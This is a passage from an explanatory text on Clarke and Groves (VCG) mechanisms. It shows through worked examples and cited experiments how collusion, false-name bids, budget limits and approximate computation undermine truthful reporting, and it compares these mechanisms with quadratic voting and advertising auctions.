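| Best ranking rule (one object) | Highest bidder wins 95% of the time with 10 bidders, 99.4% with 14 | Always, for agents neutral toward risk | None about values |
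| Posted price or option (two agents, one object) | About 92% of the maximum on average in simulations | Always | Distribution, to choose the price |
| Qualified majority vote | Ignores how strongly people feel | Always | Typical gains and losses, to choose the threshold |
| Expected-externality mechanism | Efficient | On average, if the others are truthful | Correct distribution, shared by everyone |
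| Groves-Ledyard mechanism | Efficient in equilibrium | No reports of valuations; each message is best given the others' | Agents must anticipate one another's messages |
| Unknown payment rule | Efficient | Only if agents judge by the worst case | Agents' attitudes to unknown probabilities |

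## How the taxes fail in use, and how the failure shows

The proof that truth is the best report considers one agent at a time. It assumes that the agent acts alone under a single name, can pay whatever tax it owes, and understands the rule, and that the designer finds the best decision. Each of these assumptions fails in some practical cases, and the failure often, but not always, shows in the total tax.

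### Two supporters and a bridge nobody should build

Suppose the bridge costs 90, split into equal shares of 30, and is worth 35, 35 and 0 to the three agents. Together they value it at only 70, so they should not build it. Agents 1 and 2 can get it anyway if each reports 90.

| Reports | Decision | Taxes of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total tax | Utilities of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 0 (the truth) | Don't build | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, −10 |
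| 90, 35, 0 | Build | 25, 0, 0 | 25 | −20, 5, −30 |
| 90, 90, 0 | Build | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5, 5, −30 |

If only agent 1 exaggerates, it is pivotal and owes 25, more than the 5 it gains. If both exaggerate, neither is pivotal, because either exaggeration alone would get the bridge built. Nobody pays a tax, and the group loses 20. Any two reports above 60 have the same effect. The pact doesn't need a contract, because agent 1 can't gain by reporting truthfully while agent 2 keeps reporting 90. But agent 2 has to trust agent 1, because agent 2 would owe 25 if agent 1 reported truthfully.

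*The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) reports that Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no Groves mechanism is safe from collusion, even if only a single coalition of two or more agents can form. Tideman and Tullock had argued in 1977 that all group processes have this weakness, including markets and majority voting. Their point holds for this bridge, which a majority vote would also have approved. But a coalition needs more than half of the voters to control a majority vote, while two agents can overrule a thousand under the Clarke mechanism if reports have no upper limit.

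The total tax falls from 10 to 0 here, but a zero total alone doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the same three reports would be honest if the bridge were worth 90 to each supporter. A designer has more reason to suspect misreporting if hardly anyone owes a tax over many contested decisions.

In an auction, collusion shows as a low price. If agent 2 agrees to stay out of the auction for the single object, agent 1 pays 4 instead of 7. A pact between agents 1 and 3 gains them nothing, because agent 2 still sets the price. *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue. A seller can limit the damage with a reserve price, but will then sometimes fail to sell. If there is no seller, the pact between agents 1 and 2 does no harm, since the object still goes to agent 1 and less money leaves the group.

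Gantner and colleagues tested whether people actually form such pacts. Their 80 subjects played ten rounds in groups of five, three on one side and two on the other, and everyone knew everyone's values. Each group decided on four projects, and two of these set the sides against each other:

| | Worth to each of the three | Worth to each of the two | Group total | Total tax if all are truthful | Total tax if the three collude |
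|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | −20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Delta | 10 | −40 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

Reports could range from −60 to 60. If the three all reported −60 on Beta and 60 on Delta, they got their way on both projects whatever the other two reported, and paid nothing. Subjects who couldn't communicate rarely did this, even with experience. When members of the same side could chat by computer for five minutes, they colluded, and more strongly as the rounds went on, although the chat was anonymous and no agreement was binding. In the published version, *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) explain the main features of the data with a model in which people make errors and hold beliefs about how correlated their own side's errors are.

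The total tax would reveal the collusion on Beta but not on Delta, where the loss to the group is larger. A designer can try to keep the members from talking, but that would also keep them from discussing the project's merits. Csóka's balanced mechanism removes the gain from joint lies, but the designer has to know the distribution of types.

### More bidders and less revenue

Agent 1 values items A and B at 2 as a pair and at nothing separately. Agent 2 values A at 2, and agent 3 values B at 2. The efficient decision gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 3, for a total of 4. As in the earlier example with values of 10, neither winner owes a Clarke tax, because the other winner's value alone matches agent 1's.

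| Bidders | Best total value | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 0 |

Adding a bidder lowered the revenue from 2 to 0, which can't happen in an auction of one object. The seller also gave away items for which agent 1 had offered 2. This happened because the items are worth more to agent 1 together than apart. If agent 1 valued each item at 1 and the pair at 2, agents 2 and 3 would pay 1 each. A designer can detect the problem by recomputing the total tax, leaving out one bidder at a time, and checking whether it rises.

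Now suppose that agents 2 and 3 are one person, who values the pair at 1. Bidding under one name, this person loses to agent 1's bid of 2. But by using two names and bidding 2 for one item under each, the person wins both items and pays nothing, and the group's total value is 1 instead of 2. Two separate losing bidders could do the same by agreement. The trick fails if agent 1 values each item at 1, because the person would owe 2 for items worth 1. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, cite a 2004 paper by Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara that describes such false-name bids as a new fraud in internet auctions.

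Rebates can make this worse. Bailey's rule again pays out although no tax came in, because the total tax would be 2 if either one of the names were removed. Each name gets 2/3, so the person behind them collects 4/3 on top of two free items. Cavallo's rule again pays them nothing, because the total tax is already zero at the actual reports. Cavallo notes that Bailey gave up the no-deficit guarantee to balance the budget on average.

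Bidders can still exploit Cavallo's rule by using false names in a single-object auction. If agent 3, who values the object at 4, adds a second name that bids 0, there appear to be four bidders. Each of agent 3's two names receives a quarter of 7, so agent 3 collects 3.5 instead of 2.33. The money left over falls from 2 to 1.5, so judged by that amount alone, the fraud looks like an improvement.

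The direct remedy is to verify who the bidders are, but this gives up anonymity and easy entry. Another is to raise the winners' payments until no losing bidder has offered more for the items than the winners pay. Agents 2 and 3 would then have to pay 2 between them, perhaps 1 each. But if agent 2 reported a value of only 0.5, the two would still outbid agent 1. Agent 2 would pay at most 0.5 and agent 3 would have to cover the rest, so truthful reporting would no longer be the best choice.

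### Bidders who can't pay

In the truthfulness proof, an agent's payoff is its valuation minus its tax, however large the tax is. This doesn't hold for an agent who can't pay the tax. Suppose agent 1 values the single object at 10 but has only 5. If it reports 10, it wins and owes 7, which it can't pay. It does better to report 5, and the object goes to agent 2, who values it at 7. The group loses 3 in total value, and the total tax falls from 7 to 5.

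With one object, an agent short of money still does best by reporting the lower of its value and its budget, whatever the others do, but with several items it may have no report that is always best. Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B at 10 each, has 6 to spend, and competes with one rival for each item.

- If the rivals bid 1 for A and 5 for B, or the other way round, bidder 1 can afford both items and wants both.
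- If the rivals bid 4 for each item, bidder 1 can afford only one.

To win both items in the first case, whichever way round the rivals' bids are, bidder 1 has to report that the pair is worth at least 5 more than either item alone. If each item instead costs 4, the rule never gives a bidder with that report just one item, because the second adds at least 5 in reported value, more than it costs. Bidder 1 either wins both and owes 8, or wins nothing. Its best report therefore depends on the rivals' bids, which a Groves mechanism is supposed to prevent.

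If bidders overstate what they can pay, the failure shows as a gap between the taxes due and the money collected. If they understate their values to stay within their means, the total tax can look low. The designer can let winners borrow or pay in instalments, but then somebody has to bear the risk of default. Otherwise, the designer can accept reports capped by wealth and give up the efficient decision. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* cites a 1998 study by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale of standard auctions with budget-constrained bidders.

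### Decisions that are only nearly the best

An agent in a Groves mechanism wants the decision with the highest total value, and reports truthfully because the rule will then choose it. With many items and package bids, finding that decision can take too long, so a designer may use a quick approximate method. One such method accepts the highest bid, then repeatedly accepts the next-highest bid that still fits.

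Suppose agent 1 truthfully bids 10 for items A and B together, agent 2 truthfully bids 7 for A, and agent 3 truthfully bids 7 for B. The quick method gives agent 1 both items, for a total of 10, although 14 is possible. If the designer also uses this method to compute the Clarke taxes, agent 1 owes 14, the total the others would have had without it, and ends up 4 worse off than if it had bid nothing. Agent 2 also has a reason to lie. If it bids 11 for A, the method gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 3, which raises the true total to 14. Agent 2 then pays 3 for an item it values at 7, so it gains 4.

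The errors can also produce a deficit. Suppose there is a third item, C, agent 1 now bids 10 for all three, and agent 4 bids 11 for C. The method accepts agent 4's bid, which rules out agent 1, and then accepts agents 2 and 3. The others get 14 with agent 4 present, but without agent 4 the method would have found only 10 for them. Agent 4's tax is therefore −4, so it receives 4 for winning. With exact computation, a Clarke tax is never negative and a winner in an auction never owes more than its bid, so a negative tax or a winner owing more than its bid is a sign that the computation has gone wrong.

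A designer can restore the proof by fixing a smaller set of decisions before seeing the reports, then finding the exact best decision in that set. For instance, the designer could always sell A and B as one lot. In the two-item example, agent 1 would then win the pair and pay 7. Truth would again be the best report, but the group would forgo 4 in value.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory subjects often misreport even when the assumptions about money and computation hold. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (2000), Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac had groups of five or ten people decide on a public project under the Clarke mechanism. They told each subject the rule and their own value, but not the others' values. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful, and the bids didn't get closer to the true values with practice. The failure also cost much more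 than the researchers had expected, and they left the reason open.

Mori and Kawagoe (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, offered an explanation. In any given situation, some lies do as well as the truth, so subjects who try different reports learn little about why the truth is the safest one. In the original bridge example, agent 1 gets the same utility whether it reports 70, 66 or 700. When Mori and Kawagoe gave subjects detailed payoff tables as well as the rule, the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47%.

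Another explanation is that many truthful mechanisms also have Nash equilibria with the wrong decision, as Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out. Csóka gives an example from the second-price auction. Bidder 1 values an object at 0 or 2, and bidder 2 values it at 1 or 3. Bidder 1 always bids 0 and bidder 2 always bids 3. Neither can gain by changing their bid, since bidder 1 would have to pay 3 to win and bidder 2 already wins for nothing. When the values are 2 and 1, the object goes to bidder 2, who values it less, and the total tax is zero.

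Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared the Clarke mechanism for a yes-or-no project with a Groves mechanism in which each person has an ideal level of the public good. Truth-telling is the only Nash equilibrium of the second mechanism. Subjects received payoff tables for both. Groups reached the truthful equilibrium outcome 50% of the time under the Clarke mechanism and 81% of the time under the second mechanism.

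The party example shows why choosing a quantity helps. Archie, whose ideal number of guests is 20, loses 6 if he reports 26, whatever the other two report, because every false number moves the result away from the one that is best for him after tax. In Paul Healy's 2006 comparison of five mechanisms, groups of five also chose a quantity, and the VCG mechanism was the most efficient, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*.

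Homma and colleagues ran a newer test of the yes-or-no case with 80 students in Tokyo. In each of 20 rounds, pairs decided whether to carry out a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one member and 13 to the other. Half the students used the Clarke mechanism with equal cost shares. The others made voluntary contributions, which funded the project if they reached 20 and were refunded otherwise. The students saw only payoff tables, with no explanation of either rule.

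Under the Clarke mechanism, students with a value of 9 chose a best report 74% of the time, and those with a value of 13 did so 82% of the time. Both did so in 61% of rounds. The mistakes rarely changed the decision, and in 93% of rounds the pair's reports formed a Nash equilibrium in which the project was built. But the pairs gained little from building it. The project was worth 2 more than it cost, and under truthful reports the student with a value of 13 would pay a tax of 1. Because reports had to be whole numbers, the student with a value of 9 could report 8 instead of 9 without losing anything, and did so in 224 of 400 rounds. This raised the other student's tax to 2, which used up the whole gain.

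With voluntary contributions, 78% of pairs settled on 8 and 12, and each member gained 1. The project went ahead less often, in 79% of rounds, but the students kept more. This advantage seems to depend on people knowing each other's values. In an earlier version, Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also ran sessions in which students knew only their own payoffs. These students played the Clarke mechanism about as well as before but chose equilibrium contributions less often, and the gains under the two rules no longer differed significantly.

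Payoff tables are a limited remedy outside the laboratory. Homma and colleagues call them somewhat unrealistic for actual applications, and a table for a large group with unknown preferences would be unmanageable. Gantner and colleagues note that computer scientists widely use the VCG family to allocate tasks and resources among programs. This may be because software can follow a truthful strategy without being confused by it.

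### The verdicts, the uses and who gets the money

Ausubel and Milgrom's title describes a lovely theory that few people use. Michael Rothkopf titled his 2007 paper *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process is Not Practical*. Lalley and Weyl (2018) cite both papers in *Quadratic Voting* to support their view that Vickrey's exact scheme is usually impractical. They object that even a very small group can manipulate it by colluding, and that it requires large and highly uncertain payments in real money, which may be unjust when wealth is unequal.

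For collective decisions, Lalley and Weyl propose quadratic voting, in which people buy votes with a budget of "voice credits", and v votes cost v² credits. Suppose a voter gains 2u if option A wins instead of B and thinks each vote has a chance p of deciding the result. The best number of votes maximises 2puv − v², which gives v = pu. If everyone has the same p, votes are proportional to values, and the option with the higher total value wins. A central clearing house receives the credits, so nobody earns money from the outcome. Truthfulness is no longer a dominant strategy, because the best number of votes depends on p, which each voter has to estimate. The result is also only approximately efficient, although in Lalley and Weyl's main model the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of voters N grows.

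Lalley and Weyl mention spectrum and internet advertising auctions as the narrow settings where new mechanisms have been used. In an advertising auction, the platform that owns the web page collects the taxes and wants a high total. If each advertiser can take only one slot on a page, none wants a package, so the zero revenue of the two-item example can't arise.

The best-known advertising auction is related to the Clarke mechanism but is not a Groves mechanism. Under its generalized second-price rule, which Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz analysed in 2007, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. Suppose two slots bring 100 and 80 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 7 and 4.

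| | Top slot pays | Second slot pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke mechanism | 460 | 320 | 780 |
| Generalized second price, truthful bids | 700 | 320 | 1,020 |

Under the generalized second-price rule, the first advertiser gains 300 by bidding truthfully but would gain 480 by bidding 6 and taking the second slot at 4 a click, so truthful bidding isn't its best choice. These auctions show that people will accept a price set by other people's bids, but they are therefore weak evidence against critics of the Groves taxes.

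In the supply-chain proposal of Bergemann and colleagues, the retailer receives the total tax and has to pay when it is negative. Suppose a joint delivery plan saves a supplier 30 and costs the retailer 10. The supplier pays a tax of 10, and the retailer gets a credit of 30 for the supplier's benefit, so the total tax is −20. Covering this deficit cancels the retailer's gain of 20, so the supplier keeps the plan's entire net saving of 20.

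The activity fee works as if the retailer overstated the value of its usual just-in-time orders by a fixed amount. With a fee of 8, the supplier pays 18. If the retailer overstates the value by a percentage instead, the charge follows the size of the deal more closely, but the computed plan may no longer be the best. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a retailer who both takes part in the mechanism and runs it has limited credibility. The supplier can't see whether the retailer's reported values are honest, and it pays one more unit for each extra unit of overstatement.

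The proposal also depends on computation. A coordinator sends each party prices and a suggested plan, each party answers with the plan it would prefer, and the coordinator adjusts both until the parties' plans agree. Bergemann and colleagues note that this process reaches the best plan when utilities are concave. Each party's tax requires another run without that party. If the runs stop early, or if a supplier can ship only full truckloads, the tax is a difference between two approximate totals and can be too high or too low.

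Csóka also describes a mechanism for tenders, introduced in the earlier paper *Efficient Teamwork*, that avoids a total tax. Candidates for a project know their own costs and risks, and submit offers whose payments depend on how the work turns out. The mechanism doesn't need a distribution of types, but the buyer selects the team by first-price tendering, which pays the winners what they ask for. Candidates therefore have a reason to ask for more than their costs, just as bidders in a first-price sealed-bid auction have a reason to bid less than their values.
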